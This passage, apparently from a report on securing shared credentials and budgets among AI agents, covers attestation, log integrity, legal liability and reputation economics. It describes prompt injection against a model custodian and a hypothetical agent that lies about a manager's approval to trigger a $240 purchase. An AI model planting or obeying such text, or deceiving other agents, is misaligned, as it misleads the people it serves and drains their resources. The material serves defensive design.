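The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could place inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory and recover the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a program that has no protection, and the firm's checks will still succeed. The manufacturers do not claim to stop such physical attacks. The attacks matter less to a firm that keeps the server in its own building than to one that wants protection from the company that owns the server.

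### Fixed code and language models as custodians

Attestation is most useful when the firm can predict what the measured program will do. Fixed code that compares requests with a list of rules gives the same answer to the same request, so the firm can test it in advance. But it cannot check anything the rules don't cover. If the coding agent asks to rename a column in the customer table, the code can check the table's name and the approver's signature, but not whether the change will break the billing software.

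*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted intermediary for tasks that require judgement about private information. Suppose two firms want to know whether their confidential research plans overlap, without revealing them to each other. Cryptography can compute a precisely defined function of two secrets, but nobody has a practical definition of "overlap" between two documents. In the proposal, both firms send their plans to a model they have agreed to trust. The model keeps nothing afterwards, unlike a human mediator, who could make the same judgement but could not forget the plans. Controls around the model restrict what information can leave, perhaps to a single yes or no.

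This proposal is only partly suited to custody, because the model must retain nothing from each exchange, and a custodian has to track how much of the $500 is left and which approvals the agents have already used. Fixed code would still have to keep the ledger and the keys while the model assessed individual requests.

A larger difficulty is that the model reads text written by the parties it serves, and each of them may gain by deceiving it. A research plan, for example, could contain a sentence instructing the model to answer "no overlap". The NCSC's warning that a language model is a confusable deputy applies to a custodian as much as to an agent, and a manipulated custodian holds more credentials than an agent does. Attestation does not solve this, because a model's hash identifies the model but cannot be used to predict how it will respond to a new document.

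Restricting the answers to yes or no does not fully protect the secrets either. Each answer can reveal one bit, so ten well-chosen questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. One firm could submit invented plans, each about a different chemical, and learn from the answers what the other firm is working on. A model that retains nothing between exchanges cannot detect this pattern, so the fixed code around it would have to limit the number of questions.

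A custodian can still get some benefit from a model that can only block requests or send them to a person. Fixed code first checks each request against the firm's rules and approvals, and the model reviews those that pass. An agent that deceives the model gains nothing that the rules did not already allow, although planted text could make the model block legitimate work. Only the fixed code should have access to the keys, because anything a model reads may appear in its output.

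### Who should run the custodian

The firm can run the custodian itself, pay an outside company to do so, or divide the job among several independent parties. If the firm runs it, it has a reason to do the job well, because it suffers the loss if it doesn't. No outsider holds its keys, and it can change the software whenever it likes. This arrangement is less attractive to others whose agents share the resource, because the firm would be deciding between its own agents and theirs.

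The safety of self-management also depends on how the firm installs updates. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, which put them at risk during the attack. Pinned versions protected both LiteLLM's hosted service and the firms that ran its Docker image themselves, so either kind of operator can take this precaution.

An outside company may have better security staff than a small firm, but it is a more attractive target because it holds many customers' credentials. Hartman describes a hosted version of CB4A in which the customer runs only the identity software next to its agents. He notes that the provider must keep customers' policies and vaults apart, that the distance adds delay, and that some laws may require credentials to stay in a particular country. The provider would also run the policy component, the delivery component,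 the vault and the log, so a dishonest provider could control all the parts that CB4A separates. To prevent this, the customer could keep the policy component and the log and let the provider run only the delivery component and the vault.

The provider's interests can differ from the firm's. If the provider charges per request, it earns more when the agents make unnecessary calls. If it sells access to models, it has a reason to favour its own models over a competitor's. It may also want to play down a breach, or be unable to warn its customers about one. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that the project owner's account closed the public report of the LiteLLM attack as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch inferred that attackers had taken over the author's accounts. Customers who relied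 on that page could easily have missed the warning.

Several independent parties can each hold a share of a signing key, so that none of them can act alone. This suits agents with different principals, who may not trust any one operator. It is slower and more expensive than using a single custodian, and fewer services support it. The parties' software also needs to be independent, because if they all automatically install the same malicious update, the attacker gets every share.

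The firm could reasonably let an outside broker hold the paid API key for its three agents, because a spending cap at the provider limits the loss. The firm has more reason to hold the production key itself.

The firm needs to be able to leave whichever custodian it chooses. It should keep the owner's login for each service outside the custodian, so it can cancel the old keys and create new ones without the custodian's help. Copies of the rules and the log should be in a format that another custodian can read. Any money still reserved for unfinished operations must stay blocked until they are settled, or the new custodian could spend it again.

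If the firm is leaving because of a break-in, it should cut off the old custodian completely before creating any new keys, to avoid repeating Aqua's mistake. Its agents will have to stop work in the meantime.

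## Records, attribution and liability

Suppose the firm's three agents each have a copy of the production key, "prod-1", and a table of old customer orders is deleted. The database log records only that prod-1 deleted the table at 14:06. A developer may also have copied the key months ago. The log entry does not show who used the key, what task the deletion was part of, or whether anyone approved it.

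*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that static API keys do not prove who is using them. Lending an agent a person's login causes a similar problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026) points out that the agent's actions then look identical to the person's in every log, so investigators cannot tell which of them was responsible.

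If the database allows it, the firm can give each agent its own key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper, recommends short-lived identities tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, so that the log also records which version acted. Neither measure adds the request or the approval to the database's log.

### The same deletion in the custodian's log

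If the custodian alone has the key, every use starts with a request to the custodian, which can therefore record much more than the database does.

| Question | Entry for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The coding agent, in session 412, working for the head of engineering |
| What did it ask for? | Deletion of the table "orders_2019" |
| Who approved? | The database administrator at 14:03 and the security engineer at 14:05 |
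| Under which grant? | Grant 118, for one deletion of that table, expiring at 14:15 |
| What happened? | The custodian sent the command at 14:06 and the database confirmed it |
| What did it cost? | $0.40, settled against the shared budget |

The log format in Hartman's CB4A broker design covers most of what the firm needs to record. Each entry lists the agent's identity, the service and action, the permissions and their duration, the decision and the approver. A reference number links the entries for one request. The entry contains a hash of the agent's request, not the request itself, so the firm also has to keep the original. The format has no field for cost, which the firm would have to take from its budget ledger using the same reference number. The format also has room for only one approver, although the production key should need two.

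A custodian that acts as a proxy can record every request and reply. If it acts as a broker and issues a temporary token, it can record only the token's permissions, so the firm needs the database's log to find out what the agent did with the token.

The table is also only the custodian's account of events. If the log includes the approvers' digital signatures, an investigator can check the approvals without trusting the custodian. In the SUDP protocol, the signed approval is sent with a key that helps unlock the stored secrets, so the log should keep the signature but not the key.

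### How a hash chain exposes a change

An ordinary log is a file that an administrator can edit. A hash chain makes edits detectable by calculating each entry's hash from its text and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the text of entry i and hᵢ is its hash.

In a toy version, the entries are amounts of money. Each new hash is 10 times the previous hash plus the new amount, reduced to its remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 0, and the agents spend $20, $45 and $30.

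| Entry | Amount | Stored hash | Hash if the second amount is $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | $45 | 51 | 21 |
| 3 | $30 | 55 | 46 |

If someone changes the second amount from $45 to $15, anyone who recalculates that entry's hash gets 21 instead of the stored 51. The forger can replace 51 with 21, but then the third entry's hash should be 46, and the log still has 55. Replacing 55 with 46 makes the chain consistent again. Others can then detect the forgery only if they have a copy of the original final hash, 55.

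The toy calculation is too weak for real use. Changing $45 to $142 leaves every hash the same, because the two amounts differ by 97. Real systems use hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Outside copies also help detect deletions. If the third entry is removed, the remaining two still have correct hashes, so only someone who knows that the chain had reached 55 can tell that one is missing. Principals who share a custodian should compare their copies, because the custodian could show each of them a different chain.

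### Events that never reach the log

If a custodian uses the production key without writing an entry, the chain remains intact. The firm can catch this by comparing the chain with the database's own log, the same check it would use to find agents that bypass the broker. Hartman also has the firm place decoy credentials in the vault. No legitimate task needs them, so any attempt to use one indicates that someone has accessed the vault, even if the log has no record of it.

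The chain also leaves out anything the agents do without the custodian, such as messaging each other or reading files on their own machines. And it cannot show whether an approval was wise. In the Anthropic study described earlier, most testers approved a dangerous command, and a log would have recorded each approval as valid.

### A separate keeper for the log

An attacker who takes over a custodian that keeps its own log can rewrite the entries and recalculate every hash. Hartman therefore puts the log in write-once storage under separate control, where neither the component that approves requests nor the one that handles keys can change or delete an entry. An attacker would then have to break into both the custodian and the log's storage to hide what happened. Hartman's description of the log relies on hash chains, but his feature list includes them only in the most advanced of three versions.

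For the firm, the record keeper could be an outside company or a department whose administrators have no access to the custodian. The record keeper must receive entries as they happen, because a custodian that sends them once a day has up to a day to alter them.

A detailed log can also expose private information. It shows when the database administrator works and how quickly she approves requests, and the research agent's searches could reveal a planned takeover before the firm announces it. The firm can keep the entries itself and send the outside keeper only their hashes, which are enough to detect changes. Each entry must then be hashed together with a secret random value. Otherwise, the keeper could work out a short entry, such as a payment amount, by hashing every likely value until one matched.

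Write-once storage can also conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased. The firm can store personal details and a random value outside the chain, and record only a hash of the two in it. If the firm later deletes both, the chain stays intact, but investigators lose that part of the evidence.

### Three questions about one purchase

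Suppose the research agent falsely tells the coding agent that its tests need a $240 dataset and that a manager has agreed to the purchase. The coding agent asks the custodian to buy the dataset, and the custodian pays from the shared $500. The custodian's log accurately shows that the coding agent spent $240, but it doesn't mention the research agent because the research agent's message never went through the custodian.

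To find out which agent caused the loss, investigators need the messages between the agents as well as the payment record. They could run the coding agent again on the same task, with and without the research agent's message. If it bought the dataset in 18 of 20 runs with the message and in one of 20 without it, the message very probably prompted the purchase. The comparison is less reliable if the provider has since updated the model. The coding agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and may be wrong about what influenced it.

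The research agent may itself have read planted text. That would affect how the purchase is classified under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new term for AI.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a control incident as significant, uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies or controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. It treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. If the research agent made up the manager's consent by itself, the purchase could be a control incident. If it followed instructions planted in a web page, the purchase would not count as one on that basis,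 though it could still be a security incident.

Which principal is responsible for the purchase is a separate question. If the firm runs all three agents, it bears the loss whatever the cause, unless the seller refunds the purchase. Finding the cause then mainly helps the firm decide what to fix. If a contractor runs the research agent, the firm may have a claim against the contractor. A signed delegation chain can show that the agent was the contractor's, but not how their contract divides losses.

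*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists an owner's denial of responsibility among the threats that agent identity systems should address. It proposes binding each agent's actions cryptographically to a responsible person, which would make it hard for the contractor to deny owning the agent. The contractor could still argue that the firm had given the agent bad data, or that the coding agent should have checked with the manager.

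The custodian may share the blame if it skipped a check it had agreed to make. If the firm's rules let the coding agent buy anything under $250, the custodian did its job, and the firm chose a loose rule. If purchases over $100 needed a manager's signature and the custodian accepted the coding agent's word instead, the custodian made an avoidable mistake. Both the contractor and the custodian may then be at fault, since the false message and the missing check each contributed to the loss.

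### When a program's actions bind its user

The law that would settle such a dispute mostly predates AI agents and is largely untested on them. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on a 2026 industry conference, notes that the law of delegation was developed for human representatives such as estate agents.

In the United States, an AI agent is probably not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rules for a human agent who exceeds their authority therefore apply to a program only by analogy, if at all.

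Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can still form a contract for their users even if no person reviewed what the programs did. An electronic act is attributed to a person if evidence shows that it was theirs, and this can include evidence about the security procedure that identified them. The seller of the dataset could therefore use the custodian's log to hold the firm to the purchase. The Act does not specifically address an agent that acted on another agent's false message.

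The firm would also struggle to blame the software. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That decision doesn't bind courts, and it concerned a chatbot that answered questions rather than one that spent money.

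### The custodian's duties and the payment rules

A company that runs a custodian is a legal person, so it can be the firm's agent in law even though the AI agents can't. Under the *Restatement*, an agent that holds a principal's property must keep it separate from other property and account for money it receives and pays out, unless the two agree otherwise. These duties resemble the ledger and log described above. If the contract lets the custodian mix the $500 with its own funds and use it, the firm will usually be only a creditor and may recover little if the custodian goes bankrupt.

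It is less clear that these duties apply to an API key. England's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories, but leaves courts to decide which things qualify. An API key is a poor candidate because it works equally well for everyone who has a copy. The firm would do better to rely on its contract with the custodian and on the law protecting confidential information.

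A negligence claim in the United States requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Many states restrict negligence claims between parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial, so the custodian's contract would probably matter more than negligence law for the $240. If negligence law applies, following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though the industry had not generally adopted them. Similarly, a custodian could not defend poor key storage merely by showing that many others store keys the same way.

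Under payment law, liability depends more on whether a purchase was authorised than on who was at fault. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on the conference panel that Biometric Update covered, said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. In the United States, Regulation Z generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit also covers business cards, although a business with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The firm gave the coding agent authority to make purchases, so the card issuer would have a strong argument that the dataset purchase was authorised, however badly the agent had been misled.

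Article 4A of the US Uniform Commercial Code, which covers bank transfers by businesses, can bind a customer to a payment order it never authorised if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The customer can avoid liability by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. This would be hard to prove if the customer's own AI agent had sent the order with valid credentials.

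The EU's second Payment Services Directive is more favourable to the payer. A provider's record that somebody used a payment instrument does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. But businesses can agree to waive this protection, so the firm should check its contract.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Official guidance can influence a negligence case as evidence of reasonable practice, but US guidance on agents is still incomplete. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began its project with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper requested public comment on how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it, but did not answer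 these questions.

In August, NIST recommended giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. It also warned that approval fatigue undermines the accountability approval is meant to provide.

Final guidelines on protecting access tokens followed in September. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), cloud providers are responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, while customers set access policies and review permissions. They must cooperate on revoking access and investigating incidents, and organisations should keep logs that can support an investigation. The guidelines mainly cover tokens signed with public-key cryptography, so they largely don't apply to the firm's static API key.

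NIST then published ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity traceable to whoever launched it and a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when more is at stake. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

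These principles are a starting point for a practice guide with worked examples, which NIST has yet to publish. The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The project has since expanded from business to consumer uses, but the concept paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work.

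## Why reputation is weak when agents can be replaced

Suppose an outside agent asks to join the firm's three agents. It offers to collect market data and requests part of the $500 budget and some of the 100 daily calls to the paid API. It presents a public key and a record of 200 completed jobs with an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. The firm cannot find out who runs the agent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. The outside agent comes from an open environment, so if it takes $200 and disappears, the firm has nobody to sue. The custodian can still keep the keys and cap the agent's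 spending, but to choose the cap it has to judge how the agent will behave, and it has little evidence except the agent's record.

### What counts as the same agent

A track record helps only if it belongs to the agent now requesting access. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that gives it tools and memory. The agent's controller, whoever runs it and collects its earnings, can change any of these and keep the agent's name. The number of running copies, the cryptographic key and the principal can also change.

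| What changes | Example | What the old record still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The controller switches to a cheaper model | Very little about skill or resistance to planted text |
| Instructions | "Stay within budget" becomes "finish at any cost" | What the agent is able to do, but not how it will behave |
| Memory | The controller erases it, or an attacker plants text in it | General ability, but not whether the agent now follows planted text |
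| Running copy | The controller starts 50 copies | How each copy tends to behave, but not what 50 can do at once |
| Cryptographic key | The controller replaces it, or a thief copies it | Everything if the old key signed for the new one, and nothing if a thief is using it |
| Principal | The owner sells the agent | Ability, but not whether the new owner is honest |

An agent's record of past jobs can help predict its performance and deter cheating. Changing its model, instructions or memory makes the record less informative about what the software can do. The software has no savings or career to protect, so a bad rating deters cheating mainly by threatening the future earnings of whoever controls the agent. If the owner sells the agent without changing its software, the record still predicts its skill, but the new owner may care much less about keeping its good reputation.

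The key is the easiest of these for a custodian to check, but the other five can change while the key stays the same. Attestation could reveal a change of software but not a change of owner. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with replaced code or with behaviour that varies by topic. The paper proposes linking the responsible user, the agent's code and the identity that carries the reputation. A custodian could then discount the record whenever the code changed. It would still need a rule for how much to discount, because an agent whose developer updates it every week would otherwise never build a record.

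### A good record as a source of authority

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue for relying on reputation. They define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each party assigning work sets for a particular task. The outside agent's record might therefore meet the firm's threshold for market research but not for the production key.

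In this framework, an agent's authority grows with its track record. Less trusted agents face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, an agent whose score is above a threshold can get standing permission. High-stakes tasks each need separate permission, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an agent's score drops suddenly, the system cancels its active tokens throughout the delegation chain.

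The firm could let the outside agent spend $10 at first, $50 after 20 good jobs and $200 after 100. This would save money on monitoring, because the firm could focus its checks on agents it knows little about. It would also give the controller a reason to behave well, since a damaged reputation would reduce future earnings.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can inflate its score by accepting only easy jobs. The 200 jobs behind the 4.9 rating may all have been file conversions, which are little evidence of how the agent handles money. One remedy is to replace the single score with signed credentials for specific skills. Another is to score how the agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning. The second is less convincing because a cheating agent can also write a clear explanation, which is why Hartman's broker ignores an agent's justification. Clients may also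 lie, for example by reporting false failures to drive out a competitor.

Zhang and colleagues report no experiments on the framework, but they cite earlier work in which gossip about past conduct helped stabilise cooperation among agents despite incomplete information and unreliable feedback. They note that such work has mostly relied on conventional identities, so it gives little reason to expect that gossip would restrain a controller that can discard an agent and start another.

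### The cost of distrusting newcomers

A computer can create a new key in a fraction of a second, so an operator can quickly replace an agent that has a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a similar problem among people on the early web, where anyone could abandon a name with a bad reputation and come back under a new one.

In their model, many players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every period, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

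When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous period. When players can change names freely, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 and return under a new name, looking like an innocent newcomer. The group could deter this by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

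A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway, so starting again under a new name costs as much as cheating gains. With a large group, rare mistakes and a tenth of the players leaving each period, established players have to do this in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation under these conditions. The group loses a share

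α / (2 − α)

of the value of full cooperation, where α is the fraction of players who leave each period. At 10 percent turnover the loss is about 5 percent, and at 25 percent it is about 14 percent. A market in which controllers replace their agents often would therefore pay more for its distrust than a stable one.

Making newcomers earn trust also burdens the honest ones. The paper recounts a case in which somebody posing as a 15-year-old girl deceived an online group for parents of premature babies. Members then agreed to give a coordinator proof that they were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. The firm's equivalent would be paying the outside agent late, or less than its work is worth, until it has a record. A developer with an excellent new agent might take it elsewhere.

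An entry fee for each name would deter name changes and let the firm trust newcomers sooner. But people differ in how much a fee hurts them. In an example from the paper, wealthy players care about a unit of money a hundredth as much as poor ones. If players stay for ten periods on average, a fee above about 10 keeps poor players out, but it takes a fee of about 100 to deter wealthy players from changing names. Similarly, a fee that would stop a well-funded attacker from replacing its agents could exclude a student with one honest agent.

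Friedman and Resnick also conclude that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than dues that pass from newcomers to established players. This is a reason against the rising caps in the DeepMind framework, but it isn't decisive, because every round in Friedman and Resnick's game has the same modest stakes, whereas a custodian also uses a low cap to limit what it can lose to one bad agent.

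### One controller with many agents

A controller can run many identities at once and present them as unrelated, without waiting for one to get a bad reputation before creating the next. This is a Sybil attack, which Douceur analysed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

Max-min sharing counts each agent once, so a controller can get a larger share by registering more agents. For example, an outside controller might register one or more agents that each claim 60 of the 100 daily API calls, while the review, coding and research agents want 20, 50 and 60.

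| Outside identities | Review | Coding | Research | Outside controller, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 57 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 75 |

Under proportional sharing, a controller would gain nothing by splitting one claim of 60 into four claims of 15, although the rule still rewards exaggerated claims. A quota for each principal would also remove the reward for adding agents, but only if the custodian could tell which agents belong to the same principal.

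The custodian might ask each identity to prove that it is separate. Douceur shows that, without a trusted authority, the only direct proof is a task that one participant could not perform alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the custodian tests the identities at different times, one machine can take the tests in turn and pass as any number of participants. Cloud computing weakens even the simultaneous test, because an attacker can rent a thousand machines for the few minutes it lasts.

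Letting accepted agents vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If the custodian admits any agent that three accepted agents recommend, a controller that gets three identities in can use them to recommend as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that, without a central authority to certify identities, a large system can prevent Sybil attacks like this one only under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly identical resources, and everyone would have to check all the identities at the same time.

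A controller can also use extra identities to fake an agent's reputation. The 200 clients who rated the outside agent may all belong to its controller. In that case, the controller is paying itself for the jobs and loses only the marketplace's fees. If the marketplace charges 2 percent, 200 fake jobs at $10 each cost $40. Outside agents should also not count as separate parties in joint approval, because one controller may be behind several of them.

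### How much a reputation can secure

A simple test shows how much a threatened reputation is worth as a deterrent. Let G be what the controller gains by cheating once, K the cost of entering again under a new identity, and π the profit the agent earns in each period. After cheating, the agent earns nothing for n periods while it rebuilds its record, and then earns π again. Cheating does not pay if

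G ≤ K + π × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

The discount factor δ is the present value of a dollar received one period later. With a profit of $10 a week and a discount factor of 0.95, the first lost week costs the controller $9.50 and the second about $9.03. Rebuilding costs about $122 in lost profit if it takes 20 weeks and about $18.50 if it takes two.

The right-hand side is the most the custodian should entrust to the outside agent on reputation alone. If re-entry is free and a new identity takes 20 weeks to earn the same standing, the agent should never be able to take more than $122 at once. If it takes only two weeks, the limit falls to $18.50, and both limits are far below the $500 budget.

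A prudent limit would be lower, because the custodian has to guess most of the numbers. A controller that expects to leave the market soon gives little weight to later profit, so with a discount factor of 0.5, even 20 lost weeks cost it only about $10. A controller that can buy a fake record for $40 in an afternoon loses almost no time, so the ceiling is roughly $40. One that already has a second agent with a good record loses even less.

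The ceiling also applies to the total the agent could take from all its clients. If the $10 is the agent's total weekly profit and five firms each entrust it with $100, it can take $500 in one day and lose only one reputation. Each custodian could still believe that its own $100 was safely below the $122 ceiling.

The test compares the controller's gain with the controller's loss and leaves out the harm to the firm. A controller who deletes the customer database may gain little and still ruin the firm, and a malicious one may want the damage for its own sake. A record of cheap, well-executed jobs, however long, cannot justify giving the outside agent the production key.

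### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

The test treats the possible gain as fixed, but a better record usually brings an agent more business, and so more money it could take. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this. Its main application is to agents that trade through blockchains, which publish each identity's history but let anyone create a new identity.

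An agent's record in the model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. Its level is how good the ratings are, and its maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine demand, the amount of business clients give the agent. In the numerical examples, demand is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so it is zero if either is zero. An agent with a level of 0.9 has a demand of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1, and a demand of 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9.

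In each period, the controller chooses between two options:

honesty = f × v − (cost of quality) + δ × (value of the next record)

cheating = θ × v − K + δ × (value of the record after cheating)

Here v is demand, f is the fee on each dollar of business, and θ is the fraction of the business a cheat can take. The value of a record is the most the agent can earn from that point on. An honest agent's controller also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves later ratings. Gatta and colleagues define temptation as the value of cheating minus the value of honesty.

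A better record increases the value of both options, so the question is which increases faster. The researchers find an exact answer for a limiting case in which one period's work leaves the record unchanged. An honest agent then collects its fee in every period, which is worth f / (1 − δ) per dollar of business. A cheat collects θ per dollar once. Without a deposit, temptation therefore grows with reputation when

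θ > f / (1 − δ).

In most of the paper's examples, a cheat can take 70 percent of the business and an honest agent earns a fee of 6 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth 60 cents per dollar of business, which is less than the 70 cents from cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95, they are worth $1.20. The following table applies these figures to an agent that can attract at most $100 of business a period. It assumes that re-entry costs $5 and that a new identity gets $1 of business a period.

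| Business per period | Honesty, δ = 0.9 | Cheating, δ = 0.9 | Honesty, δ = 0.95 | Cheating, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $12.00 | $9.54 | $24.00 | $10.14 |
| $40 | $24.00 | $23.54 | $48.00 | $24.14 |
| $80 | $48.00 | $51.54 | $96.00 | $52.14 |

For the less patient controller, cheating becomes more profitable than honesty once the agent has about $45 of business. Its best strategy is to work honestly while the agent is small and cheat once clients trust the agent. For the more patient controller, honesty's advantage over cheating grows as the business grows.

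Graduated authority works well with a patient controller but lets an impatient one steal more, and the custodian can't tell which it is dealing with. The custodian can still influence both the controller's future profit and the amount it could steal. If it gives the outside agent more jobs as its record improves, but keeps the amount within the agent's reach at any moment the same, future profit grows without increasing the possible theft.

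In the model, an agent that cheats may keep its old name or have to restart. If it keeps its name, its score may hardly fall. For example, when each new rating counts for 1 percent of the score, one theft lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.99, and the agent keeps its long history. If it has to restart, it loses both the score and the history. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future records, cheating is more attractive when the agent keeps more of its reputation afterward. The custodian should therefore shut out an agent it catches stealing instead of just giving it a bad rating. Even this punishment becomes weaker as agents can build up new identities more quickly.

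### What deposits change

A deposit gives the controller something to lose besides its reputation. In the model, an agent must deposit a fixed share of the business it handles, and it loses the deposit if it cheats. An honest agent gets its deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime, which costs it a fraction *a* of the deposit each period.

For the impatient controller with $80 of business and a = 3 percent, cheating is worth $51.54 and honesty $48.00 without a deposit. A 20 percent deposit reduces these values to $35.49 and $43.20, which makes honesty the better choice. This deposit is enough because the controller also counts future profit. Under the same formulas, removing the temptation within a single period, ignoring the future and the cost of good work, would require a deposit of about 61 percent.

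Deposits become less effective when tying up money is expensive. Over its lifetime, an honest agent pays a / (1 − δ) for each dollar of deposit, while a cheat loses the dollar once. The honest agent pays 30 cents in the example, but $1.50 if a is 7.5 percent and the discount factor δ is 0.95. A larger deposit can then make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the limiting case, this does not create new situations in which cheating is profitable, as long as a is smaller than the fee. Such an agent already gained much more from honesty than from cheating, and the deposit only narrows the difference. If the cost of the deposit exceeded the whole fee, honest work would lose money and the deposit might encourage cheating, but that case is left to future work.

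A deposit also leads honest agents to do worse work, because it makes each dollar of business less profitable and so gives the controller less reason to spend on quality that would attract more. This result assumes that the agent never cheats. Under the same assumption, controllers spend more on quality as the record matures and less as the score rises, since an agent with a nearly perfect score has little left to gain. Because deposits lower quality, Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest one that prevents cheating. They also suggest making the deposit cheaper to hold by paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses.

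The researchers then solved the full model by computer, using a grid of 300 levels and 300 maturities, and measured the share of records at which an agent gains by cheating. Larger deposits, more patience and forced restarts generally reduced that share. When records changed slowly, the results closely matched the exact formula. When new ratings counted for more, up to 20 percent of the score, the temptation to cheat could rise with reputation in some ranges and fall in others.

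These are properties of the model, not measurements of a market. The researchers chose the 70 percent and the 6 percent without estimating them from data. The share of possible records at which an agent gains by cheating is also different from the share of agents that would cheat, because real agents may mostly have a few kinds of record.

The model leaves out fake ratings and controllers with several identities, both of which would make reputation weaker than it appears there. It also assumes that every agent that cheats loses its deposit. But if the outside agent delivered a worthless dataset, the custodian would have to establish whether the agent had cheated or just done bad work before keeping the deposit. The firm could also reject a good dataset to claim the deposit.

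## How custody works without stable identities

A controller can abandon an agent along with its reputation, so the custodian needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent's continued existence. The custodian can tie the agent to a principal who remains accountable, hold a deposit that the controller would forfeit by cheating, or give the agent access to so little that its identity hardly matters.

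### Where each substitute is available

Reid and colleagues distinguish their three tiers of governance partly by the basis for trust. An organisation that governs every agent knows where each one came from. Organisations that accept common rules rely on those rules or on whoever runs the shared environment. In an open environment, each side distrusts the other by default and relies only on what it can verify.

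| Substitute | One governing organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable principal | The organisation itself | A member bound by the agreement | Only if the agent can show who authorised it |
| Money at risk | Rarely needed | Deposits and an agreed judge, if the rules provide for them | Deposits or escrow arranged job by job |
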